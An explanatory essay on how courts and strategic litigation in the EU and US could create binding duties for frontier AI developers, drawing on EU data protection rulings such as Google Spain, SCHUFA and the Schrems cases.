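# Courts and strategic litigation as a route to binding rules on advanced AI

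## How does a court case become a rule for a whole industry?

Strategic litigation means bringing or supporting a court case to change law or policy beyond the outcome for the parties. Campaigners use it on civil rights, migration and the climate, and companies use it against regulation they dislike. In Europe it has had an especially large effect on data protection, where much of what companies must do with personal information comes from judgments, often in cases that individuals and small organisations started. Lawsuits about artificial intelligence are now moving through European and American courts, while legislators still disagree about what to require of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. How much of this judges could settle depends on fairly ordinary legal rules and procedures, which differ a good deal between the European Union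 and the United States.

### What makes a case strategic

Van der Pas (2021), in *Conceptualising strategic litigation*, examined how the term is used on the websites of twenty campaigning organisations and in the top results from three databases. Almost a third of the database results did not clearly define it. From the others, van der Pas drew a set of conditions that a case must meet to count as strategic litigation. An affected party, or someone acting on its behalf, takes or intends to take legal action before a judicial body. They use the action to seek legal, political or social change beyond the individual case or interest. They also make tactical choices, such as which court to approach or which argument to hold back for a later case.

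In "regular" litigation, by contrast, the lawyer's only aim is to win for the client's benefit. If someone sues a company for €500 after a data leak, that is an ordinary compensation claim. The same claim is strategic if a campaign group pays for the lawyers because it wants a top court to rule that distress alone deserves compensation. A case can also become strategic partway through, when an organisation spots its potential and takes it up on appeal, though on van der Pas's definition it can't become strategic after the judgment. Because the test is what the litigants intend, it includes many cases that change nothing and excludes some ordinary compensation claims that change the law by accident.

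Scholars disagree about who counts as a strategic litigant. Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon (2024), in *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*, write that European legal scholars tend to reserve the term for civil society groups pursuing the common good, while American scholars, who have studied conservative legal movements closely, more often accept any goal. They prefer the broader definition, and note that companies brought more than 30% of European climate cases between 1993 and 2022. They also treat the concept as a matter of degree, whereas van der Pas wants conditions that a case either meets or fails. Fahey, Terpan and Zahn, introducing a special issue of the Nordic Journal of European Law (2024), adopt van der Pas's wording but concede that the term's meanings are "highly contestable".

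The term "strategic litigation" is more useful for AI if it covers lawsuits with any goal, as van der Pas's conditions allow. A developer that sues to strike down a safety law is then litigating strategically, just like a parents' group that sues the developer.

### How a judgment reaches people who were not in court

A judgment formally binds the parties. Whether it binds anyone else depends on what kind of judgment it is and which court gave it.

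In common-law countries such as the United States and Ireland, a court case becomes a rule for an industry mainly through precedent. Lower courts must follow the legal reasoning of the courts above them. In one case, a wooden wheel collapsed on Donald MacPherson's new Buick while he was driving. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the older rule manufacturers generally owed a duty of care only to their direct buyers. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick still owed MacPherson a duty. From then on, New York's courts applied the same rule to other manufacturers. Courts elsewhere did not have to follow the decision, but over the next decades they did.

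Judges can also bind an industry by interpreting a statute. Legislators write in general terms, and once a high court has settled what a phrase means, that reading applies to everyone the statute covers. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests", and judges decide what that phrase covers. Legislators who dislike the interpretation can amend the text, but changing the rule is much harder if the judges based their reading on a constitution or on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects both privacy and personal data.

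Invalidation is a blunter route, because when a court with the power to do so strikes down a law or an official decision, everyone who relied on it loses it. In 2015, a complaint by one Austrian law student ended the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States. Invalidation removes a rule without replacing it, but whoever drafts the replacement has to take the court's reasons into account.

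Finally, competitors may copy terms that one defendant had to accept in a settlement or under an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Those terms do not bind the rest of the industry, but a rival may reasonably expect to be sued next, and its insurers may expect the same. In 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers settled with 46 states and accepted limits on their marketing. Dozens of smaller companies later joined the settlement, partly because states passed laws that made staying out expensive. Without such pressure, copying is unreliable, since a company that thinks nobody will sue it can carry on as before.

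### A question to Luxembourg, step by step

Most cases reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, through a preliminary reference, which is a question on EU law that a national court sends it in the middle of a case. References made up 580 of the 889 new cases in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*). Lenaerts, Gutman and Nowak (2023), in *Preliminary Rulings on the Interpretation of Union Law*, call the procedure "an indirect route" for checking whether member states comply with EU law. *Remling* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) is a convenient example because the dispute was about the procedure itself.

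Like every reference to the EU's Court of Justice, the case began with a national claim. A Moroccan man whose wife and children were Dutch applied for a residence permit in the Netherlands. The authorities refused in October 2019 because he already held a Spanish one. He sued, lost before a district court in March 2021, and appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. He complained, among other things, that the district court had not referred a question to the Court of Justice.

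The national judges alone then decide whether to refer a question to the Court of Justice. The parties can ask for a reference but cannot insist on one. Lower courts may refer, but a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do so unless the question is irrelevant to the outcome, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The Council of State thought the man's point was already clear from earlier rulings and wanted to dismiss his appeal with a stock formula, as it normally did. Its immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits in 2020–2023 and reasoned 85% of them in this summary way. In December 2023 the Council asked the Court of Justice whether it could go on doing so without naming the exception it relied on.

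The national case then stops until the answer arrives, although the national court can still order protective measures, according to training material from EIPA, a European public-administration institute. In Luxembourg, the parties to the national case may file written arguments, as may the European Commission and member state governments. Four governments did so in this case. A campaign group that wants to take part generally has to join the case at national level first, so it needs to know about the case early.

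After a hearing in March 2025, an Advocate General delivered an Opinion in June. The Court currently has eleven Advocates General, members who publicly advise the judges on how to decide cases. The Opinion "is not binding", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*. Advocates General wrote Opinions in 36% of the references that the Court completed in 2025.

The judges ruled in March 2026 that a top court that declines to refer a case to Luxembourg must give specific and concrete written reasons why one of the three exceptions applies. It must do so whenever a party raises a question of EU law, even if nobody has asked for a reference. Guillermo Íñiguez, a researcher in EU law at Yale Law School, told Courthouse News that litigants should now understand better why their case stays at national level. The gain for strategic litigants is modest, because a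 national court can still keep a case from reaching Luxembourg.

The Court of Justice answers the question of law, and the case then returns to the referring court, which has to apply the answer in deciding the dispute, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Preliminary references* explains. The man was still waiting for the Dutch court's decision almost six and a half years after the refusal. The Court of Justice took 27 months of that, well above the 2025 average of 16.9 months for references. An urgent procedure is available for matters such as child abduction and asylum, and it took 3.4 months on average.

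The Court of Justice's answer reaches other courts through the same three exceptions. Another top court that meets the same question may skip the reference because the Court of Justice has already ruled, but it must then follow that ruling. If it wants to depart from the ruling, it must ask again. A dispute over one residence permit therefore changed how the top courts of 27 countries must write their judgments. These are the legal requirements, but Cebulak and colleagues warn that a referring court may circumvent the interpretation it receives or openly refuse to adopt it, and that a government may not comply.

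Since October 2024 the General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice, has handled references in six fields, including value added tax, customs and compensation for air passengers. Data protection and AI are not among the six, so references on those subjects still go to the Court of Justice.

### Why campaigners rarely sue the EU directly

An annulment action is a shorter path on paper, because the applicant asks the General Court to strike down an act of an EU institution, with no national case and no reference. The obstacle is standing, the conditions a person or group must meet before a court will hear their claim. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a private applicant can challenge an act addressed to them, an act "of direct and individual concern" to them, or a regulatory act that concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures.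 Since a 1963 ruling, individual concern has meant that the act affects the applicant because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, so a measure that affects the whole population does not meet the test. The applicant must also have an interest in the result, which means that annulment must bring them some legal consequence or advantage.

The General Court's *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v European Commission* (2017) shows how strict the EU's standing rules are. Digital Rights Ireland, a non-profit company that defends internet freedoms, challenged the Privacy Shield, an adequacy decision in which the Commission found that the United States protected personal data well enough for companies to transfer it there freely. The group argued that its own data might be transferred because it owned a phone and a computer, but the judges replied that a company has no personal data of its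 own in the relevant sense. The group also argued that it held its supporters' data. The judges replied that the Privacy Shield only permitted it to transfer that data and imposed no obligation, so annulment would bring it no advantage. Nor could it sue on behalf of its supporters, who had given it no mandate, or the general public, because EU law does not in principle allow actions in the public interest.

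The case ended there after fourteen months, and the judges ordered the group to pay the Commission's costs. The United States, Microsoft and six European governments had asked to intervene on the Commission's side. The judges never had to consider whether the Privacy Shield was lawful. Less than three years later, the Court of Justice struck it down in a case referred by an Irish court.

A company that receives a fine or an order from the Commission does not face these difficulties, because the decision is addressed to it. The firms that the EU regulates can therefore use the direct route, while their critics mostly have to find a national case and a willing judge.

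### What a plaintiff can claim in the United States

To sue in an American court, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, which is a legal ground for suing found in a statute or in case law. For harm to people or property, it is usually a tort, a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which a court can order compensation. Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was, and blasting with explosives is a traditional example. Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm from a defective product. Whether the plaintiff must also prove carelessness depends on the state and the type of defect.

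In federal court the plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order could remedy. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money. Some plaintiffs also ask for an injunction, which matters more for future conduct. In a class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position. In the nearest European equivalent, the representative action, an authorised organisation sues on behalf of many affected people.

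### An American lawsuit from complaint to appeal

The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the causes of action but makes no law. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if every allegation were true, the law would give the plaintiff no claim. To rule on the motion, the judge has to decide a question of law, sometimes a new one, such as whether a piece of software is a "product". Lawyers in other cases will cite the written decision, and other judges may find it persuasive. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court.

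If the claim survives, discovery begins. Each side can demand internal documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery creates no law, but the evidence it produces may matter a great deal to journalists, regulators and later plaintiffs, unless a court order keeps it confidential. Either side can then seek summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial because there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. The result is again a reasoned decision that other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

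At trial, a jury typically decides what happened and how much the defendant owes. Jurors normally give no reasons, so even a verdict for hundreds of millions of dollars sets no precedent. A verdict instead influences the industry by changing what other defendants and their insurers expect to pay.

Binding precedent comes from appeals, in which judges review the trial court's legal decisions. A published opinion from a federal court of appeals binds the federal trial courts in its region. Its reach is still limited because tort law is mostly state law, so a duty that exists in California may not exist in Texas. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law, and when it hasn't settled a question, a federal court can often only predict how it would rule.

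Many cases settle, which can happen at any point. A settlement is a contract, often a secret one, that binds only those who sign it and ends the case before an appeal court can rule. A defendant that expects many similar claims therefore has good reason to settle the ones it might lose on appeal. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal at once, but a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must usually wait until the case ends, and it may well settle first. Early rulings for plaintiffs are thus likely to stay in the trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other courts. In the EU, by contrast, a national judge can refer a legal question to the highest court and get a binding answer before deciding the dispute.

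Ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs and that a public authority enforces, can bind a whole industry without a court case, because legislators name the companies and the duties in advance. When a court awards damages against one developer, its competitors learn mainly that a certain kind of accident is expensive. They have an obligation only if a lawyer at a company that nobody has yet sued can state what the company has to do and can expect a court to enforce it. When would rulings from European or American courts create obligations of that kind for frontier AI developers?

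## What did courts add to the data protection law that EU legislators wrote?

Data protection is the obvious European precedent, because companies that nobody had sued changed their practices after the Court of Justice ruled against others. Legislators wrote the basic duties, set up regulators and gave people the right to complain, and judges then decided whom those duties covered and how much they required.

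### What the legislators supplied

EU data protection law is built on the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which required every member state to pass a similar law. The directive aimed to support commerce as well as protect individuals, so member states could no longer block data flows to one another on privacy grounds. Its definitions were very broad. Personal data meant "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", processing meant almost anything done with that information, and the controller, who carried the duties, was whoever determined the purposes and means of processing.

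A controller had to collect data for a specified purpose, hold no more than that purpose needed and keep it accurate. It also needed a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's rights did not outweigh. People could ask to see their data, and to have it erased if the controller was breaking the rules. In each country an independent data protection authority heard complaints and could order erasure or ban the processing. Anyone unhappy with its decision could appeal to a court, and most of the later cases reached the courts this way.

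The Charter then prevented ordinary legislation from overriding much of this. Article 7 protects private life, as most human rights texts do. Article 8 is more unusual, because it guarantees fair processing for specified purposes, access to one's data, correction of errors and an independent authority to check compliance. The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter in 2000, and it has been binding since 2009. Judges have used it to strike down an EU law on storing telephone records and two arrangements for sending data to the United States. They also use it to interpret vague phrases in statutes.

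The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018 with rules that bind companies directly, without national laws to implement them. Most of the definitions and principles survived, and the biggest change was in enforcement. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can have a non-profit organisation complain on their behalf, and they can go to court against a company that breaks the rules or an authority that rejects their complaint. Courts could not have created a fine of 4% of turnover themselves, but they did have to settle whose turnover counts. *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), a survey of 2025 rulings by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that judges confirmed that year that the ceiling depends on the "undertaking" as competition law defines it, which can mean a whole corporate group.

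### Rights without proof of harm

*Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003) was an early test before the Court of Justice of how far the broad definitions reached. An Austrian law of 1997 required public bodies to tell the state audit office what they paid anyone who earned above a threshold, about €82,000 a year in 2000. The audit office thought it had to publish the figures with names, to press public employers to keep salaries down. Several employers, including a province, two towns and Austrian Airlines, withheld the data or removed the names, and the audit office took them to the Constitutional Court. Two employees of the public broadcaster sued separately to stop the disclosure.

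The judges held that the Directive covered the processing of personal data in general, apart from the exceptions it listed, because any personal data can move between member states. The audit office and the Austrian and Italian governments had argued that the Directive did not apply, because it existed to build the internal market and auditing Austria's public accounts did not stop anyone from working in another country. The judges then held that an employer who passes named salary data to a third party interferes with private life, even if the information is not sensitive and the disclosure has inconvenienced no one.

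People who object to such a disclosure therefore do not have to show first that they lost a job because of it. The judges took this point from a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Austria could still justify publishing the names if that was necessary for the proper management of public funds, and the judges left that question to the Austrian courts. To get compensation, a claimant must have suffered some damage, but McCann FitzGerald report that fear or annoyance can now be enough.

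The judges also held that individuals could rely on several of the Directive's provisions in a national court to set aside a conflicting national law, which mattered for later litigants. The Austrian government had argued that these provisions left member states too much discretion for individuals to rely on them in this way.

### *Google Spain*, phrase by phrase

In January and March 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. A Google search for his name still led to them in March 2010, although the proceedings had ended years before. He complained that month to Spain's data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google. The authority let the newspaper keep its pages, because a ministry had ordered the notices to attract bidders, but it told Google to remove the links. Google sued, and in February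 2012 Spain's National High Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, noting that search engines of this kind had appeared after the Directive was adopted.

In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union depended on the meaning of a few phrases. Google argued that it did not "process" personal data, because its software indexed everything without separating personal data from the rest. On this point the judges kept close to the literal text, holding that a search engine does everything listed in the definition of processing: collection, retrieval, recording, organisation, storage and disclosure.

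Whether Google was the "controller" was a harder question, because it did not know what was in the notices and had no power over the newspaper's page. The judges held that it was, because Google determined the purposes and means of its own indexing and a narrower reading would defeat the aim of "effective and complete protection". This overstated the legislators' aim, since the Directive's preamble mentions only a "high level of protection". The judges had a better factual argument, that a search on someone's name assembles scattered pages into a profile that no single page provides.

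Google also argued that its American parent company ran the search engine while Google Spain only sold advertising. The Directive applied to processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in a member state, and the judges noted that the establishment did not have to do the processing itself. The advertising paid for the search engine and appeared on the same page as the results, so the judges found the two "inextricably linked". Legislators later went further in the GDPR, which also covers companies with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU.

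The duty to remove links came mainly from Article 12(b), which gave people a right to erasure where processing did not comply with the Directive, "in particular because of the incomplete or inaccurate nature of the data". Nobody disputed the accuracy of the auction notices, but the judges read "in particular" as introducing an example, so breaches of the Directive's other conditions also gave a right to erasure. Those conditions required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose, and barred a controller from keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The judges therefore concluded that lawful processing of true information can become unlawful over time. This follows if the purpose of showing a link can expire for one particular person, but that test fits awkwardly with a search engine, whose purpose is to find whatever is online.

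The judges still had to weigh the interests on each side. Article 7(f) allowed processing for legitimate interests unless the person's rights overrode them, and Article 14 let people object on "compelling legitimate grounds". Reading both articles in light of Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, the judges held that a person's rights override "as a rule" both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The person does not have to show that the link causes any harm. An exception applies if, for instance, they play a role in public life. This presumption is the part of the ruling with the least support in the Directive, since Article 14 if anything put the burden on the person objecting. The judges never mentioned Article 11 of the Charter, which protects freedom of expression and information.

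Submissions to the court show roughly what the judges added to the text of the law. The European Commission and the governments of Spain, Italy, Austria and Poland all thought that a search engine quite clearly processed data as a controller. Only Spain and Italy agreed with Costeja González that people could demand the removal of a link because it might harm them or because they wanted the past forgotten.

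After the ruling, every search engine operating in the EU had to examine removal requests on their merits. Unless an exception applied, it had to delete the link from the results for the requester's name, even if the page was lawful and stayed online. Private companies now made the first decision about what the public could easily find, though a person whose request failed could go to the data protection authority or to court.

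Legislators were already working on a right to be forgotten, which the Commission had proposed in January 2012, a month before the Spanish court's reference. The phrase appears in the heading of Article 17 of the GDPR. Under that article, people can have their data erased if, for example, the controller no longer needs it, they have withdrawn their consent or the processing was unlawful. Legislators included an express exception for freedom of expression and information, which the judges had neglected. They also reversed the burden of proof when someone objects to processing. The company must now show compelling grounds for continuing, which is close to the presumption in *Google Spain*.

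Yet Article 17 does not mention search engines, so a reader of the statute alone would not learn that Google must hide a link to a lawful newspaper page, or in which countries. The Court of Justice settled the question of countries in 2019, holding that EU law does not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide.

### From Facebook's terms to a train ticket

Judges have had just as much influence on when a company can use people's data without asking them. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from sources beyond the social network, including Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites, according to an article on PYMNTS. Facebook, now Meta, relied on its terms of service to justify the practice. It sued, and a German court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a competition authority could apply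 the GDPR at all and whether any of the GDPR's legal grounds covered the practice.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority investigating an abuse of dominance may find a GDPR breach, but must take account of what the data protection authorities have decided. Its more far-reaching holding was that data processing is "necessary" for a contract under the GDPR only if it is "objectively indispensable", meaning that the contract's main subject matter could not be achieved without it, according to the Court's press release, republished by IEU Monitoring. The judges doubted that personalised content passed this test. They also held that personalised advertising could not justify the data processing at issue as a legitimate interest without the user's consent. A dominant company can still obtain consent, but its dominance is relevant to whether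 users give it freely, and it must prove that they do, as the law firm Harneys explained in *European Court of Justice rules against Meta on dominant position abuse* (2023).

Readers immediately disagreed about how much this ruling prohibited. The privacy campaign group noyb wrote in *European Court of Justice declares Meta's GDPR approach illegal* (2023) that the judges had "largely closed the doors" on using data beyond the core service without consent. *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, a more cautious legal analysis, says that early reports that Facebook must now ask for consent to personalised advertising were confused. The cautious reading is probably more legally accurate, since the judges were answering questions about one practice and left the final assessment to the German court. The disagreement made little practical difference to Meta, which announced within a month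 that it would move to consent for personalised advertising in the EU.

In January 2025 the Court of Justice applied the contract test to a company that has little in common with Facebook, a French seller of train tickets. It held that the seller could not make customers choose between "Mr" and "Mrs", because the information was not objectively indispensable to carrying them by rail. Judges had turned the legislators' word "necessary" into a test that a lawyer for any online shop could apply. Many organisations reviewed what they collect after the ruling, according to McCann FitzGerald.

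### Credit scores and the logic behind them

The two rulings closest to AI concern credit scores, which are statistical predictions of whether someone will pay. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 1995 Directive contained a similar rule, but the Court of Justice did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes.

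The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023. Lawyers usually call the case *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. She complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court.

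The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges held that the word is broad enough to include calculating a score, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges seem to have been most concerned about the gap in protection that the opposite answer would leave. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

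The judges also read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid one. The ruling matters for AI companies because a supplier cannot escape the rule just by leaving the final decision to its customer. But it covers only outputs that are about a particular person and that the customer relies on heavily.

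On the same day, the judges ruled on how long credit agencies may keep records of people whom an insolvency court has released from their remaining debts. The agencies' own code of conduct allowed three years, but the public register deleted the entries after six months. The judges held that agencies may not keep the records longer than the register does, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). They also held that national courts must be able to review an authority's decision on a complaint in full, although SCHUFA had argued for a much more limited review. This second ruling probably matters more than the retention limit, because it lets every disappointed complainant reopen the substance of the case.

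In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet sued, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It then provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. The information the woman had received indicated that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

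When she went back to court, an expert advised that she needed the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor and a list of scores from a twelve-month period for comparison. The Vienna court asked the judges in Luxembourg what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". They compared the language versions, some of which suggest usefulness and others importance, and decided that the information must be both useful and important. They held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

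A company does not satisfy that right by providing only a formula or an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The company must explain the decision even if the process is complex. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore does not allow Austria's rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

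Legislators had mentioned a right "to obtain an explanation" only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding. The safeguards in Article 22 itself are human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision. The judges made the explanation enforceable by reading it into the right of access in Article 15. To define its content, they drew on existing guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities asked companies for simple explanations. The case did not require the judges to decide whether anyone could give a layperson a short and honest account of the principles that a large neural network "actually applied".

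### Why the Court of Justice had so much influence

The simplest explanation for what courts added is that legislators left words such as "necessary", "relevant" and "legitimate" undefined, and judges rely on the Charter to decide which interests to take especially seriously. This explains the rulings on who is a controller and what counts as processing well, but not the presumption in *Google Spain* that privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding information.

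Some scholars call the Court activist, meaning roughly that the judges pursue their own policy where the law leaves them a choice. Fahey, Terpan and Zahn connect this to the "integration through law" school, some of whose followers hold that the Court made up for deadlock among governments between 1966 and 1986. Data protection fits that account rather poorly, because governments were not deadlocked and did not undo *Google Spain* when they adopted the GDPR two years later. Leaving the ruling in place is only limited evidence that they approved of it, since they could not easily have reversed a reading that rested on the Charter. The charge of activism is strongest on free expression, where the judges ranked two fundamental interests and cited the Charter articles for only one of them.

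The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argues in *Eurolegalism* (2011) that the EU's central administration is too small to supervise companies across the continent by itself. EU legislators therefore write rights that people and firms can enforce in court, and Europe has moved towards the American style of regulating through lawsuits. More recent work by Kelemen and others, cited by Fahey and colleagues, describes the EU as a "law state" that "lacks coercive and administrative capacity". This would explain why the GDPR includes complaint rights and court remedies.

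But public authorities were involved in these cases too. The Spanish authority had ordered Google to remove the links, the German one had ordered Facebook to stop combining data, and the Austrian one had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself. In each case the company sued to overturn the order. Google's and Facebook's suits turned the demands of single national authorities into rulings that bind courts throughout the EU. So many of these disputes reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg because administration was weak, but their outcomes there mostly followed from the wording of the statutes.

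### Which duties needed the cases

Without any of these judgments, companies in the EU would still need a legal ground for using personal data. They would have to answer access requests and erase data they hold unlawfully, and regulators could fine them. Article 22 would still restrict automated decisions.

The courts' clearest addition was delisting. Without the ruling, the GDPR would still have contained a right to erasure, but Google could reasonably have argued that it was not responsible for personal data on other people's pages. The Advocate General in the case had largely accepted that argument. A regulator might later have established Google's responsibility under the GDPR, though Google would probably have resisted just as much.

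It is harder to say whether the duties on credit scoring depended on the courts. The authorities' guidelines supported similar duties, and some companies would have followed them. But the regional authority in Germany had sided with SCHUFA, and the city of Vienna had sided with Dun & Bradstreet. Without a ruling from the Court of Justice, countries would probably have interpreted the law differently for years.

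The courts, in turn, depended almost entirely on the legislation. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law, so it would have been a poor basis for a suit against Google or SCHUFA. Nor could judges have derived a ban on purely automated credit decisions, with a specific list of exceptions, from a general right to privacy. Even in *Österreichischer Rundfunk*, which concerned a state's own conduct and a long-established human right, the judges could rule on the salary report only because they had first held that the Directive applied. Judges can interpret terms such as "controller" and "decision" very broadly to cover AI developers, but data protection law applies only where a system uses information about an identifiable person.

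## How long did the challenges to EU–US data transfers take?

Getting the Court of Justice to define a company's duties is likely to take years. Mario Costeja González got his ruling against Google a little over four years after he complained, and the woman in *SCHUFA* waited just over five. The dispute about Facebook sending European users' data to the United States took longer than either. Almost every step in it has a published date, so it is possible to work out how much of the delay came from the Court and how much from regulators and national courts.

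### The first complaint, 2013–2015

Under the 1995 Directive, companies could generally send personal data outside the EU only to countries with an "adequate level of protection". In 2000 the European Commission decided that American companies provided adequate protection if they signed up to a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbour.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from large internet companies. On 25 June Max Schrems, an Austrian law student and Facebook user, asked Ireland's data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. He complained in Ireland because Facebook's European users had their contract with an Irish subsidiary. About a month later the authority refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found US data protection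 adequate. It classed the complaint as "frivolous or vexatious", an Irish statutory label that covers claims with no legal prospects. Schrems asked the Irish High Court to review the refusal, and the High Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The reference arrived on 25 July 2014, according to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency.

The Court of Justice of the European Union declared Safe Harbour invalid on 6 October 2015, 27 months after the complaint, in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called *Schrems I*. The judges held that a foreign country need not copy EU law but must offer "essentially equivalent" protection, a stricter standard than the word "adequate" suggests. Under Safe Harbour, American companies had to disregard the privacy principles whenever these conflicted with national security or law enforcement requirements. CCDCOE's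 *Top EU Court Finds EU-US Personal Data Transfers Not Safe Enough* noted that the judges also followed their Advocate General in treating indiscriminate collection by US authorities as incompatible with adequate protection. The judges objected that Europeans had no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing the data those authorities held about them. They struck down the Safe Harbour decision because the Commission had never properly established that American law was adequate, and they did not rule on that question themselves.

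The judges also told national authorities to examine such complaints even where an adequacy decision exists. But only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid, according to its press release, reprinted in SCL's *Schrems* (2015). An authority that agrees with a complainant therefore has to ask a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the Irish authority did next.

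### Standard clauses and a second case

The end of Safe Harbour changed little at Facebook. The company told the Irish authority that it sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, model terms approved by the Commission in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. Other companies that had relied on Safe Harbour could sign the same clauses. In July 2016, nine months after the ruling, the Commission adopted the Privacy Shield to replace Safe Harbour. It had more detailed rules for companies and an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

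Schrems had meanwhile rewritten his complaint to cover the clauses, and submitted it on 1 December 2015. The authority provisionally agreed with him in May 2016. It thought American surveillance was probably incompatible with the Charter and that the clauses could not solve this, because a contract between two companies does not bind the NSA. But it sued Facebook and Schrems in the High Court rather than order Facebook to stop the transfers. It wanted the High Court to ask the EU Court of Justice whether the clauses were valid. The High Court heard extensive evidence on American law, with the US government taking part, and gave judgment in October 2017. It referred the question in May 2018, after refusing Facebook's request to put the referral on hold.

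The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (*Schrems II*) on 16 July 2020, seven years after the original complaint and four years and seven months after the rewritten one. The Privacy Shield did not exist when the Irish authority sued, but Facebook argued that it had since become binding on the authority, so the judges examined it too.

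The EU judges first considered how much surveillance American law allowed. Under the Charter, a law that interferes with privacy must itself clearly and precisely limit the interference to what is strictly necessary. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from internet companies. A special court approves whole programmes once a year, without checking whether the agencies have targeted individuals properly. The EU judges found no limits in the statute that would protect foreigners. A separate presidential order allowed the NSA to tap undersea cables without judicial review. A presidential directive restrained both kinds of surveillance, but the US government conceded that Europeans could not enforce it in court.

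The Privacy Shield also failed on redress. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees a remedy before an independent tribunal. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and had no special protection against dismissal. Nothing in the Commission's decision indicated that the intelligence agencies had to obey her. The judges declared the Privacy Shield invalid and refused to keep it in force for a transitional period.

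The EU Court of Justice upheld the standard clauses but required companies that use them to check whether the law of the destination country lets the recipient comply with them. If it does not, and the company keeps transferring data, the data protection authority must suspend the transfers. This suggests that the Irish authority could have acted on the complaint in 2016 without spending two years in the High Court, although the High Court had doubted the extent of the authority's power.

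### The fine and the third framework

The Irish authority opened a new inquiry into Facebook's transfers in August 2020, this time on its own initiative. Facebook challenged the inquiry, and the High Court halted it until May 2021. The company then moved to an updated version of the clauses and added further safeguards. In July 2022 the authority drafted a decision that the transfers were still unlawful and had to stop, but it proposed no fine. Four of the 47 other regulators it had to consult wanted one. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's regulators settle such disputes, agreed with the four in April 2023.

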